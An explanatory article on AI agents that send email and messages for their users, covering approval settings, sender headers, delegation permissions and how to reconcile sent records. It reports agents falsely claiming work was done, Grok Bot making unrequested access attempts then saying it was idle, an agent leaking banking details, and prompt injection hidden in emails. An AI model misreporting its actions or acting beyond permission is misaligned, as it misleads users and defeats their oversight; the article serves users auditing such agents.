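# Showing users the email and messages an AI agent sent on their behalf

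## How AI agents came to send messages for people

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions through its user's accounts, such as editing a file or sending an email. When an agent sends an email from the user's Gmail or Outlook account, the recipient has good reason to treat it as the user's own statement.

For most of the history of chatbots, the chatbot drafted a message and the user copied it into a mail program, where they could read it over before sending it. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all released products that let an agent send messages itself, under some settings without the user reading them first. Users of these products can therefore have messages in their sent folder that they have never seen. They need a way to find out what was sent in their name early enough to correct mistakes.

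### How a message gets sent

An agent can send messages for a user only after the user connects an account. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, the user opens the settings, selects the Gmail or Outlook app, signs in to the mail account and reviews the permissions the app requests. OpenAI calls the last step provider authorization because the mail provider grants the access.

An app needs separate permissions to read mail and to send it. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists both of Microsoft's, Mail.Read and Mail.Send. An app with only Mail.Read can summarize an inbox but cannot send mail. Sending also appears on Google's sign-in screen when a user connects Gmail to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Employees often cannot grant this access alone, because some Outlook actions need the consent of the organization's Microsoft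 administrator, and a ChatGPT workspace administrator must then enable the action separately.

Once the account is connected, the model has a set of functions it can call. Claude's set for Gmail, which Anthropic's *Gmail* lists in full, includes create_draft, send_message, reply and forward. To call one, the model writes a short structured request with the recipient, subject and body. The assistant's software checks the request against the user's settings and passes it to the provider, whose servers deliver the message much as they would one the user had typed. If the model calls create_draft, the message instead stays in the mailbox for the user to look at.

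How much the user sees when an agent sends a message depends on the settings. A TechRadar journalist tried ChatGPT's email feature in June and described it in *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*. ChatGPT wrote an email from a story idea and a link, then showed a box with the options Allow and Deny. Clicking Details opened the exact text. He clicked Allow, and the email reached his work inbox seconds later. With Claude, the user can review and approve an email in the conversation itself. In the example from Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, the user asks for a reply to the last email from Alex. Claude puts a draft in the email thread and shows the user its wording, and the user either sends it from Gmail or tells Claude to send it.

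The provider's permission and the assistant's rule about when to ask are separate settings that are easy to confuse. OpenAI explains that switching ChatGPT to "Always ask" only changes when it asks before using access it already has. To end ChatGPT's access to the mailbox, the user has to disconnect the account.

### What changed in 2026

Claude's earlier link to Gmail could find and read messages but not create or modify them, according to Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*. OpenAI went further in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which worked on its own virtual computer. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that the agent would ask permission before any consequential action. It also added a "Watch Mode" for email, which required the user to watch the agent work, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*.

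In June 2026, paying ChatGPT users who had connected Gmail or Outlook could ask for an email draft and send it from an ordinary chat. Digital Trends reported in *You can now send emails directly from ChatGPT on the web* (2026) that OpenAI announced the feature on June 5, and *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) lists it under June 8. It worked only on the web and, when TechRadar tried it, without attachments. Sending may have started earlier, since *ChatGPT Gets Write Access to Google and Microsoft Productivity Apps* (2026) dates the first sending through Outlook to March 18.

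OpenAI expanded the feature over the summer. On June 18 it gave users control over when ChatGPT asks before using a connected app. On August 20 it added a plugin for Apple Messages, which can send texts from a Mac and by default asks the user to approve both the message and the recipients. Five days later it added tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail or Slack channel message arrives, so an agent could begin work on an email before its user had opened it. OpenAI says that such a task pauses if it reaches an action that needs approval.

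In August, Anthropic enabled Claude's Gmail connector to send, reply to and forward email. In the announcement, quoted by 9to5Google, the company told users, "You control when it needs your approval."

Meta followed in September with Muse, a personal agent that runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and that users message in something like a text thread. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists managing email among Muse's uses. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*.

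OpenAI introduced its own always-on agents, called dots, on September 29. A dot has a cloud computer and a browser, and it keeps working between conversations. In one OpenAI example, which Engadget retold in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, a dot found that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved. OpenAI first offered dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans. It has since opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

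The October 28 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes a text channel that a dot can use to message only its own user.

### Whether the agent asks first

All four products have some built-in way of asking the user for approval. They differ in how much of this the user can turn off, and in how clearly the company explains what happens to an email under the default settings.

| Product | Default before a send | Who can change it | Source |
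|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Gmail or Outlook | Low-risk actions run without a question; higher-risk actions, which can include sending email, may need confirmation | The user, for all apps or one account; administrators in a managed workspace | OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* |
| Claude with Gmail | Claude asks before every send, reply and forward, except in Auto mode | The user; on Team and Enterprise plans, owners decide whether members may turn the question off | Anthropic |
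| Muse | Sensitive actions need approval; lower-risk tasks that the user authorized earlier go ahead | The user, who can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period | Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* |
| Dots | Built-in rules set when the dot acts alone and when it asks | The user, through custom rules and ChatGPT's app controls | Engadget |

ChatGPT's settings offer four levels of permission: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". "Allow low-risk actions" is the default unless another policy overrides it. OpenAI says that sending an email, message, comment or invitation may require additional review. A user who keeps the default should therefore normally be asked before ChatGPT sends an email, but OpenAI does not promise this every time. ChatGPT can also refuse a sensitive action without asking.

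When ChatGPT asks for permission to send a message, "Allow once" approves the message on the screen. ChatGPT sometimes also offers "Always allow", which lets later actions proceed without asking again. OpenAI doesn't offer this option to members of managed workspaces or for any action that requires additional safety review. Administrators of those workspaces choose when ChatGPT asks, either for everyone or app by app, according to OpenAI.

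Anthropic has loosened its default for when Claude asks before sending. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* had Claude ask by default before each send and made no exception for any mode. The current version excludes Auto mode, in which Claude can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions." Users who want to approve each email can work in Manual mode or, where the option exists, set the sending tool to "Always ask".

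When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel, a system separate from the agent, allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user. Keeping the check outside the agent makes sense because a model that has misread its instructions can't be relied on to tell whether it needs permission. Axios does not report whether an ordinary email counts as "sensitive" or "lower-risk", which is the most important detail for a user's outbox.

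OpenAI told Engadget that Dots use read-only tools for the research they do unprompted in the background, so they cannot send messages while doing it. In all other work, what they can do depends on OpenAI's built-in rules and any the user has added.

### Approved sends and standing permissions

Agents send messages in two ways, whatever names products give them. In an approved send, the user sees the message and allows it before it goes out, for example by choosing "Allow once." Under a standing permission, the user has allowed certain messages in advance, and the agent sends them without asking each time. Choosing "Always allow" creates a standing permission, and so does turning on Claude's Auto mode, although messages sent in that mode are still subject to an automated check.

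OpenAI writes in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that a dot has become less likely to ask for permission the user has already given. This spares people a tiresome question, but a "yes" in Monday's conversation might also cover a message on Thursday. The user would then have granted a standing permission without opening a settings page, and may not remember later what they said that allowed the message.

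When an agent must ask for approval before sending a message, the user has a chance to read it first. The user may still not read it, because people who must approve every small action start to approve by reflex, as Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios. If the agent has standing permission to send, the user doesn't get that chance, and the recipient is the first person to read the message. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* notes that if an unreviewed email contains a mistake, the recipient will probably discover it before the user does.

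Engadget's list of what can cause these mistakes includes invented facts, misunderstood requests and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent inside an incoming email, for example as white text on a white background. Prompt injection is a bigger problem for tasks that start when an email arrives, because the email that triggers the task can also carry the attack. Models also sometimes misjudge what they are allowed to do. CBS News reported that, the day before dots launched, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would hold back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen slightly short of OpenAI's standard for keeping to what it was asked and allowed to do. Dots ran on the earlier GPT-6 Astra at launch, and OpenAI has since widened the range of models behind them, so the remark doesn't measure how often dots overstep. It does show that a leading developer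 still finds the problem in its own tests.

Asking the user before every send would catch some mistakes, but it would take up time the agent was supposed to save. Users can avoid this by giving the agent standing permission to send, which can be sensible for routine mail. But they then can't see a message until after it has been delivered. If they never look, the only remaining check is a complaint from the recipient, and a customer who has just received a generous offer has little reason to complain.

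### Three errors and an invented outbox

A user who reviews sent messages mainly needs to catch three kinds of error. The message may have gone to someone who should not have received it. Its tone may not suit the person or the occasion, even if the content is correct. Or it may promise, accept, concede or waive something on the user's behalf without the user's authority.

In an invented example, Dana runs a small supplier, and an agent sends messages from her accounts. In one day it sends 24 messages. Six are approved sends, which Dana saw and allowed one at a time. The other 18 go out under a standing permission.

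Three of the 24 go wrong:

- Message 7 carries an internal price list. Dana's colleague in finance, Dan Reeve, should have received it. The agent sends it to Dan Reed, who is a customer.
- Message 15 answers a long-standing client curtly.
- Message 19 promises a customer a 10% discount and delivery by Friday. Dana had authorized neither.

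## Whose name is on the message

All 24 messages in Dana's hypothetical outbox go out under Dana's name. The customer who receives the 10% discount in message 19 can't tell from that name whether Dana typed the offer, approved it or never saw it. Long before AI agents existed, email had a way to record that one party sent a message for another, but the usual way of connecting an agent to a mailbox doesn't use it.

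### From and Sender

An email starts with a header, a block of lines that mail programs read and mostly hide. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the standard also known as RFC 5322, defines the header's From field as the mailbox of the person or system responsible for writing the message, and the Sender field as the mailbox of whoever transmits it. In the standard's example, a secretary sends a message for someone else, so the author's address goes in From and the secretary's in Sender.

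If the author and the transmitter share a mailbox, the standard recommends leaving Sender out. A missing Sender field therefore means the author also sent the message. Replies go to the From address unless the message includes a different reply address, so an answer to the secretary's email goes to the person she sent it for.

These header lines show message 19 sent in three ways. The addresses are invented. In the second and third versions, the agent has its own account and permission to send from Dana's mailbox.

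```
1. Through Dana's own account
From: Dana <dana@supplier.example>
To: customer@buyer.example

2. From the agent's account, with Send As
From: Dana <dana@supplier.example>
To: customer@buyer.example

3. From the agent's account, with Send on Behalf
From: Dana <dana@supplier.example>
Sender: Dana's AI agent <agent@supplier.example>
To: customer@buyer.example
```

The first two versions are identical. The customer learns about the agent only from the third, and only if their mail program displays the Sender field.

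The earlier email standard, RFC 822, already allowed for a program sending someone's mail. The mathematician D. J. Bernstein quotes its description of Sender as the authenticated identity of "the AGENT (person, system or process) that sends the message." RFC 5322 dropped the word "authenticated". In an internet standards discussion, *Re: Need for secured email delegation workflow* (2017), one participant wrote that the secretary's case was why the two fields were separate, but that the standard gave Sender no authentication protections. SPF, which tests whether a server may send mail for a domain, doesn't authenticate Sender either. It protects a different address that mail programs rarely display, as Microsoft's *What do we mean when we refer to the 'sender'* explains. A recipient can therefore trust a Sender line only as far as they trust the mail system that wrote it.

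Agents also make the From field harder to interpret. A secretary who types up a manager's decision is clearly not its author, but in message 19 the agent chose the words and Dana never decided on the discount. RFC 5322 allows an author to be a "system" and advises against putting a mailbox in From that doesn't belong to the author, so one could argue that the agent's address belongs there. In practice, most agents have no address of their own, so the field defaults to the user's.

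### Send As and Send on Behalf in Exchange

Exchange Online is the Microsoft service that runs many organizations' Outlook mailboxes. Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* describes its two permissions for sending from someone else's mailbox.

With Send on Behalf, the recipient's mail program shows that a delegate sent the message for the mailbox owner. In Exchange 2007, the From line showed the delegate's name, the words "on behalf of" and the owner's name, according to Microsoft's *Understanding Send As Behavior in Exchange 2007*. The owner can grant this permission in Outlook, and an administrator can grant it for any mailbox.

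With Send As, the recipient sees only the owner's name. An administrator has to grant this permission, even for Dana's own mailbox.

Dana, the mailbox owner, sees the same difference in the sent copies. A Send on Behalf message names both her and the agent, while a Send As message names only her. She may not find either copy in her own Sent Items, because Exchange can save it in the delegate's folder instead. Replies normally go to her, so she may first learn of the message from a customer's answer.

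In Exchange, Full Access permission lets a delegate open a mailbox but not send from it, as the blogger Vasil Michev points out in *Send As, Send on Behalf of and permutations*. He also writes that when a delegate has both Send As and Send on Behalf permissions, Outlook on the web uses Send As, and the recipient doesn't see the delegate's name. An administrator who wants the agent's name to appear must therefore grant Send on Behalf and withhold Send As.

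A program that sends through Microsoft's interface chooses the From address but doesn't need to set the Sender. Microsoft sets it based on the signed-in account's permissions, and rejects the message if the account has neither permission. This makes the label more dependable than a disclosure the agent writes itself, because the mail server adds the label even if the agent misunderstands its instructions and leaves out that it is an AI.

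Administrators can also bypass these mailbox permissions by allowing an application to send as any user in the organization through that user's mailbox. An agent might then send messages in an employee's name even though the employee never connected one.

### Gmail's delegation label

A Gmail account owner can add a delegate who can read, send and delete the owner's email. By default, recipients see both names. In an example from Brown University's *sent by settings for delegates and shared mailboxes*, the owner's address comes first, followed by "sent by" and the delegate's address in brackets. The owner can choose to show only their own address.

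Gmail always identified the delegate until January 2020, when Google introduced the choice to show or hide the delegate's name. Google's *New controls for displaying sender attribution for shared mailboxes* (2020) gives a reason for each setting. When an assistant answers from a chief executive's mailbox, showing the assistant's name makes clear who wrote and sent the email. When several employees answer from a shared address such as info@company.com, hiding their names lets customers treat every answer as equally valid. An administrator can set the default and decide whether users may change it, according to Google's *Let users delegate access to a Gmail account*.

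In Exchange, the label depends on which permission the delegate has. In Gmail, the owner can remove the label without changing what the delegate is allowed to do. Removing it may also make it harder for the owner to find out later who sent a message, though the evidence for this is only a forum post and a vendor's help page. Danny Dillon (2020), in *Adjust "Sender Information" Option Using GAM*, a forum discussion among Google administrators, wrote that the setting also controls what appears in Vault, Google's archive for organizations. He added that his organization's lawyers had decided against hiding the real sender. Email Meter's *delegated mailboxes* says that the company's email statistics service can't identify who sent a delegated message unless Gmail shows both names.

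Google Workspace limits delegation to users in the same organization, so an organization can use this label for an agent only if the agent has its own account.

### What an agent's message shows

An agent that the user connects to their own account sends from the user's mailbox with the access the user granted, and isn't a delegate in either system. OpenAI says that when users ask ChatGPT to work with their own email, it uses the mailbox of the Microsoft account they connected. For Gmail, Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT requests a permission Google describes as "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account". Anthropic says Claude's connector also works through the Google account the user signed in to. Since the author and the transmitter have the same mailbox, RFC 5322 doesn't call for a Sender field.

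OpenAI's help page addresses who recipients will see as the sender only for shared and delegated mailboxes, and for those it refers users to Microsoft's permissions. Neither this page nor Anthropic's guide mentions a label telling recipients that an AI was involved, but the companies could add an undocumented line to the header. A user can check by having the agent send a message to another of their own addresses and opening the full header there.

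The user's own records may not show who wrote a message either. iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT's new send email feature* reports that a test message sent from Gmail appeared in the Sent folder "just like a normal email." Dana would find the agent's emails mixed in with the ones she wrote that day, all under her name.

Microsoft's assistants can work in the same way. Copilot Cowork, an agent for Microsoft 365, can write, reply to, forward and send email within the user's existing permissions, according to Microsoft's *Application card*. Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's agents, supports an "on-behalf-of flow", in which the agent acts as if the user were performing the action, as 365 Community's *Microsoft Agent 365 FAQ* explains. The name is misleading because the flow is a way of signing in, not the Send on Behalf permission. An administrator who turns it on shouldn't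 assume that recipients will see the agent's name.

### Ways to mark an agent's messages

A user who wants to tell the agent's messages apart from their own has several options. Some of these also inform the recipient.

| Method | What the recipient learns | What the user learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account for the agent | The agent's name and address | Which messages came from the agent's account | The message no longer comes from the user, and replies go to the agent by default |
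| Send on Behalf | The agent's name and the user's | That the agent sent the message | Some mail programs may not show the Sender field |
| Label or category in the user's mailbox | Nothing | Which messages have the label | If the agent applies the label, it can miss some |
| Custom header field | Nothing, unless they open the full header | Which messages have the field, if their software can search for it | Ordinary mail programs ignore it |
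| Line in the message or signature | Whatever the line tells them | The same, when they open the message | The agent can leave it out |

An agent's actions are easiest to tell apart from a person's when the agent has its own account. Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for workplaces that is in public beta, posts in Slack as the Claude app. In most other services it acts through an account that the organization creates for it, so the service's audit log lists its actions separately from those of employees. But according to Anthropic, if a task uses an employee's personal connector, the action appears under the employee's name, so an agent with its own identity can still send email as a person.

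Microsoft also lets organizations create accounts for agents, and each account can have its own mailbox. Microsoft marks these accounts as "agentic" in the organization's directory, but Dana's customers don't see that directory, so the account's name would have to make clear that it belongs to an AI. According to Microsoft's *entra agent users*, the organization also needs a license for each account. Microsoft warns that when one person shares a file or an email with such an agent, the agent may later refer to it in responses to others. If Dana's colleagues shared their internal price list with the agent, it could include those prices in an answer to a customer.

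Send on Behalf keeps Dana's name on the message and adds the agent's. An organization could set this up by creating an account for the agent, giving that account Send on Behalf permission for Dana's mailbox, and connecting the account to ChatGPT. ChatGPT can send plain-text email on behalf of a supported delegated mailbox if the user provides the mailbox's exact address and the organization has enabled the action. It can't retrieve attachments from that mailbox, which would be a nuisance for someone who handles orders and invoices. Copilot Chat in Outlook doesn't offer this arrangement yet, but Microsoft lists sending from shared and delegated mailboxes as "Coming soon".

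The label also depends on the recipient's mail program. RFC 5322 specifies how to write the Sender field but doesn't require programs to display it. About 20 years ago, a user asked Mozilla to show the field as "On behalf of" in its mail program. The user's example mixed up the boss and the secretary, and another participant corrected it. A recipient who sees two names may not know which of them wrote the message.

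A private label helps the user without telling the recipient anything. Claude's Gmail connector can create labels and apply them to messages, so Dana could ask Claude to label everything it sends. But this relies on the agent to label its own messages, and it might fail to do so if it misread its instructions or an attacker's email misled it. The assistant's software could apply the label more reliably by doing so automatically after each send.

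A custom header field is less private than a label because it travels with the message. Resnick's "Internet Message Format" allows programs to add such fields but gives them no standard meaning. A company could use one to sort its own mail, but few customers will look for it.

A line in the message, such as "Dana's AI assistant sent this message," works in any mail program. The agent or its software would have to write the line into each message, because Gmail inserts Dana's signature only into new emails composed in its web interface, according to Google's *REST Resource*. Another option is to change the name displayed beside Dana's address. One contributor to *How to set a custom sender address using the Gmail API*, a developers' forum discussion, recommends this because Gmail replaces an unfamiliar From address with that of the signed-in account. The advice is unverified, so Dana should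 send herself a test message first.

For a business like Dana's, Send on Behalf is the best of these methods if the mail system and the agent both support it. The server adds the label, the customer can see it, and replies still reach Dana. A line in the message would reach customers whose mail programs hide the Sender field. Even together, these measures wouldn't show which messages Dana had read. The six she approved would look the same as the 18 sent under a standing permission.

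### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules on disclosure. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies them from August 2, 2026, but lawmakers have since amended parts of its timetable, so a company should check the current text for the date that applies to its system.

Two of the duties in Article 50 could affect an agent's email, and both fall on the provider, the company that develops the AI system or has it developed. If a system interacts directly with people, the provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If a system generates text, the provider must also mark the output in a machine-readable way, with exceptions that include assistance with standard editing. The mark needn't be visible to someone reading the email.

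It is less clear how the first duty applies when an agent writes under a person's name. If Dana asks for a draft, reads it and approves it, there is a good case that the AI is interacting with her and that she is writing to the customer. If the agent answers the customer under a standing permission, the AI looks much more like it is interacting directly with the customer, who has no obvious sign of this. Article 50 doesn't specifically address agents that send messages in someone else's name.

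The Act also requires organizations to disclose that they used AI to generate text, but only if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty would not cover an ordinary email from Dana to a customer.

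## Finding every message the agent sent

Before Dana can check what the agent wrote, she needs a complete list of what it sent. The Sent folder, where most people would look, may be incomplete because a mail system delivers a message and files a copy of it in separate steps. The copy may end up in someone else's mailbox, or the system may not save one at all. Asking the agent is no more reliable, because agents sometimes give wrong accounts of their own work.

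### Where Exchange saves the copy

When a delegate sends a message for a mailbox owner, using either Send As or Send on Behalf, Exchange saves the copy only in the delegate's Sent Items by default, according to Microsoft's *Automatically save sent items in delegator's mailbox in Exchange Online*. In Microsoft's example, an executive assistant copies each message by hand into his manager's folder so that she has a record. If Dana's agent had its own account, its messages would be saved there and none would appear in her Sent Items.

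An administrator can have Exchange put a second copy in the owner's folder. Each permission has its own setting, so an administrator who isn't sure which one the agent uses should turn on both:

```
Set-Mailbox dana@supplier.example -MessageCopyForSentAsEnabled $true
Set-Mailbox dana@supplier.example -MessageCopyForSendOnBehalfEnabled $true
```

These settings first covered only shared mailboxes. According to *Sent Items behavior control comes to Exchange Online user mailboxes* (2017), Microsoft extended them to individual users' mailboxes, but if a user has set Outlook 2013 to save sent items in another folder, the copies go to that folder.

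The settings guarantee a copy for the owner but not for the delegate. michev.info's *No copy of the sent item is preserved when sending as a delegate* describes an administrator who expected both to get one. Both did when the delegate sent from their own mailbox, but only the owner's folder received a copy when the delegate opened the owner's mailbox directly, for example as an additional account in Outlook. Someone who checked only the agent's account would miss messages sent this way.

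When a program sends email through Microsoft's interface, the address of its request determines which folder the copy is saved in. A request to `/me` saves the copy in the signed-in account's folder. A request to `/users/` followed by the owner's ID saves it in the owner's folder, but the program's account also needs Full Access to the owner's mailbox. The program can set `saveToSentItems` to false so that Exchange doesn't keep a copy, but Microsoft says the administrator's setting overrides this and the owner still gets one.

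| How the agent sends | Copy in Dana's Sent Items | Copy in the agent's Sent Items |
|---|---|---|
| As a delegate, through `/me` | No | Yes |
| As a delegate, through `/me`, with the administrator's setting on | Yes | Yes |
| As a delegate, through `/users/` and Dana's ID | Yes | No |
| As a delegate, with `saveToSentItems` set to false | Only if the administrator's setting is on | No |
| Through Dana's own account | Yes | The agent has no mailbox |
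| Through Dana's own account, with `saveToSentItems` set to false | No | The agent has no mailbox |

Most users should worry about the last row in particular, since most agents send through the user's own account. Microsoft describes the administrator's setting as covering messages from a delegate, so it may not cover messages sent this way. Dana can have the agent send her a test message and look for the saved copy, but one test won't show that the agent saves a copy every time.

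### Ranking the records

Dana has up to four records of what the agent sent. This table ranks them by how reliable they are as evidence that a message went out.

| Record | What it can miss | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's submission or audit log | The wording of the message; anything sent through another service | Usually an administrator | Depends on the provider, the plan and the organization's settings |
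| The Sent folder | Messages with no saved copy, and copies that someone deleted or moved | The user and anyone with access to the mailbox | Until someone deletes the copy or a retention rule removes it |
| The agent software's tool-call log | Background activity, if the software doesn't log it; what happened after the provider accepted the message | Depends on the product; sometimes only the vendor | Depends on the vendor |
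| The agent's own account | Anything missing from the history the model can read | The user | Usually as long as the conversation |

The provider's log is the first place to check because the agent doesn't write it. michev.info demonstrates two ways to check in Exchange. Searching the audit log for "SendAs" events returns the time, the two mailboxes involved, the subject and whether Exchange was set to save a copy. Message trace, which follows a message through the mail system, has an extended report that shows when Exchange accepted the message and whether it stored a copy in the owner's mailbox. An agent that uses Dana's own account isn't sending as a delegate, so message trace is the better place to look for its email.

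Dana can't tell from these logs whether a message was a good one. Message 19 would appear as an email with an ordinary subject line, addressed to a customer, and she would have to open the copy to find the discount. She should use the log to see which messages exist and the Sent folder to read them. She should also find out how long her provider keeps the log, because she may not hear about a problem until weeks later.

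The tool-call log lists each function the model called, the details it supplied and the response that came back. If a message has no saved copy, the log may be the only place Dana can find its text. The log also records failures, such as the "ErrorSendAsDenied" error Microsoft's server returns when it rejects a message for lack of permission. Dana could see from this error that the email wasn't sent, even if the agent said it was.

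But searching the log for sent messages could miss some. An agent with a browser, such as a dot, might open webmail and click the Send button, which would appear in the log as a click instead of a call to send_message.

### How often agents misreport their work

An agent's account of the messages it sent can include one that never went out or leave out one that did. *MCAIR* (2026) separates these errors with two yes-or-no judgments, one about whether the agent completed the task and another about whether it claims in its final report that it did. If the agent claims completion and the record of its actions doesn't support this, the paper calls the result "Agent Completion Unfaithfulness". It treats the mismatch as an error in the report, not as evidence that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

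*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents overclaim when they review files. The researchers gave 12 models five tasks, such as checking a set of mathematical proofs or looking for security problems in billing software. All the files fit within the amount of text each model could handle at once. The researchers used the tool calls to check which files each agent had opened, leniently counting a file if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file.

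The agents left out at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report misled the reader. In about half of the incomplete runs, the report explicitly and falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in about another quarter it didn't mention the gap. The prompts had asked the agents to explain how they scoped the review, which was an obvious place to disclose the missing files.

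These rates don't carry over to email, because sending one message is a much shorter task than reading a whole folder, and the agent can see from the provider's response whether the request succeeded. The study is more relevant to broad claims such as "I answered every customer who wrote today," which an agent can honestly make only after checking the whole inbox.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that changed records for customers, which is closer to Dana's situation. After each of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, software compared the final state of a database with what the task required. The agents failed 1,730 times. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent's last message claimed an action that hadn't happened, such as a refund. That is about 6% of all the conversations, which is the better figure for judging how often an agent's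 "done" is false.

False claims appeared in 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the system. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false claims, though he cautions that one such setting can't prove it. He also analyzed failed runs on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, including email. When the agent reported a status in these failed runs, it claimed success 76% of the time. Those runs used older models such as GPT-4o, so today's agents may do better.

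In Advani's tests, AI models that checked an agent's work by reading its conversations were poor at telling false successes from real ones. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when he gave them the full task requirements. They tended to accept an agent's claim of success when it ended the conversation confidently.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) was more encouraging. Its AI judge could generally spot a false claim of success from the agent's tool calls. In one case, an agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, but its tool call had no attachment. The two papers used different tasks and judges, so they don't establish how well a second model would check an outbox. Ordinary software can compare two lists of messages, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result.

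Counting sent messages would not catch the error in the handbook email. The email went out, so it would match in every record, but the recipient would still have no handbook. Someone checking the list should also compare attachments.

### Grok Bot's missing history

An agent can also leave out actions because it has no record of them. NewCore, a company that sells software for controlling what agents can access, reported such a case in *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026). Grok Bot is a workplace assistant from the AI company xAI. NewCore had connected Grok Bot to employees' accounts through its own gateway, which could hold a request until the employee approved it by phone. A held request expired after three minutes without approval.

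The investigation began when the gateway prompted one employee to approve requests he hadn't made. NewCore then set up a second bot on another employee's account. That employee gave it real work, approved each access it needed and turned down four offers of recurring check-ins. The next morning the bot tried to reach every application it had ever been connected to. Over five days the two bots made 31 unrequested attempts to use services including Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack.

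When the employee asked the second bot what it had done, it checked its history and said it had been idle, according to Buzzarena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation*. But the gateway's log showed 12 requests that morning. xAI confirmed that they came from a built-in feature that looks for useful work in the background. xAI's servers started these runs, and they didn't appear in the chat history, which NewCore thought probably explained the false answer, according to SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié*.

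Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri* reports that all 31 attempts were requests to read information and that the gateway blocked every one. The case therefore doesn't show that Grok Bot sent a message and then denied it. But the connected applications let it send email and post in Slack, so a background run that did send a message might leave the same gap. NewCore tested two of its own employees' accounts and has a commercial interest in the result, since its gateway held the only log. It says it also saw the check-ins on other accounts, but its announcement doesn't give a number.

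xAI has since let administrators turn the feature off, though it stays on by default. Someone choosing an agent should ask the vendor whether it can act without a message from the user, and where the vendor records those actions. If the tool-call log leaves out background runs, as Grok Bot's chat history did, comparing it with the agent's own account won't reveal them. Dana would need a record from outside the agent's software, such as her mail provider's log.

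### Slack, text messages and marketplace chats

The mail provider's log covers only email. In October, a technology executive found that Grok Bot had posted his personal banking information in a company Slack channel, according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. That post would not have appeared in his Sent folder.

Slack keeps a message in the channel or direct conversation where the agent posted it. Each message's timestamp identifies it only within its channel, so a reviewer should record the channel and the timestamp. The workspace's settings determine how long messages remain and whether people can edit or delete them. An edited message may no longer show what colleagues first read.

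Text messages are harder to track because the best record may be on the user's device. ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages sends from a Mac, so Dana would look in the Messages app there. If she deletes the conversation, or has set the app to remove old messages, she may lose the record. A phone bill doesn't show what a message said, and it generally leaves out iMessages because they travel over the internet.

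When the agent replies to a buyer on a marketplace, the reply appears in the marketplace's own inbox. The site may also email Dana a notification, which has its own identifier and which she shouldn't count as a second send. The marketplace decides how long she can see old conversations, including those about listings she has removed.

Dana should make a separate list for each service and combine them only after checking each one. If the agent answered the same customer by email and in a marketplace chat, those are two messages, and the agent may have promised the customer different things in each.

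### Reconciling the records

Reconciling means comparing the agent's list with an independent one, message by message, much as a bookkeeper compares a ledger with a bank statement. Dana can do it in five steps:

1. **Collect the records.** She chooses a period and gathers the provider's log, the Sent folders, the tool-call log and the agent's report. Logs often use universal time, so a message from the evening may carry the next day's date.
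2. **Take out her own messages.** If the log shows which app submitted each email, she can filter by app. Otherwise she has to mark the ones she remembers writing.
3. **Match by message identifier.** She looks for each identifier in the agent's report and in the provider's log.
4. **Sort the messages.** Each one is sent and reported, sent but unreported, or reported but unsent.
5. **Add the delivery status.** She marks each sent message as delivered, bounced or unknown.

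For email, the best identifier is the Message-ID, a header line meant to be unique to each message under RFC 5322. The agent may not have it. In Microsoft's example of a direct send, the server replies "202 Accepted" without returning an identifier. A program that creates a draft before sending can record the draft's identifier. Without either identifier, Dana can find the message by its full recipient address, subject and time. The recipient's name isn't enough, because she could easily mistake Dan Reed for Dan Reeve.

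"Accepted" means only that the server has taken the request. The email can still bounce, in which case a mail server sends back a notice that it couldn't be delivered. If the agent has its own account, that notice may go to the agent's inbox, where Dana won't see it. Even "delivered" means only that the recipient's mail server took the message, which may still end up in a spam folder.

In Dana's invented outbox, suppose that all 24 messages are emails from her own account. The agent reports 24 sent messages, and the provider's log also shows 24 from the agent. If Dana compared only the totals, she would conclude that the report was right. Matching them one by one gives a different result:

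| Group | Messages | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sent and reported | 1 to 10 and 12 to 24 | 23 |
| Sent but unreported | 11 | 1 |
| Reported but unsent | A reply that is still a draft | 1 |

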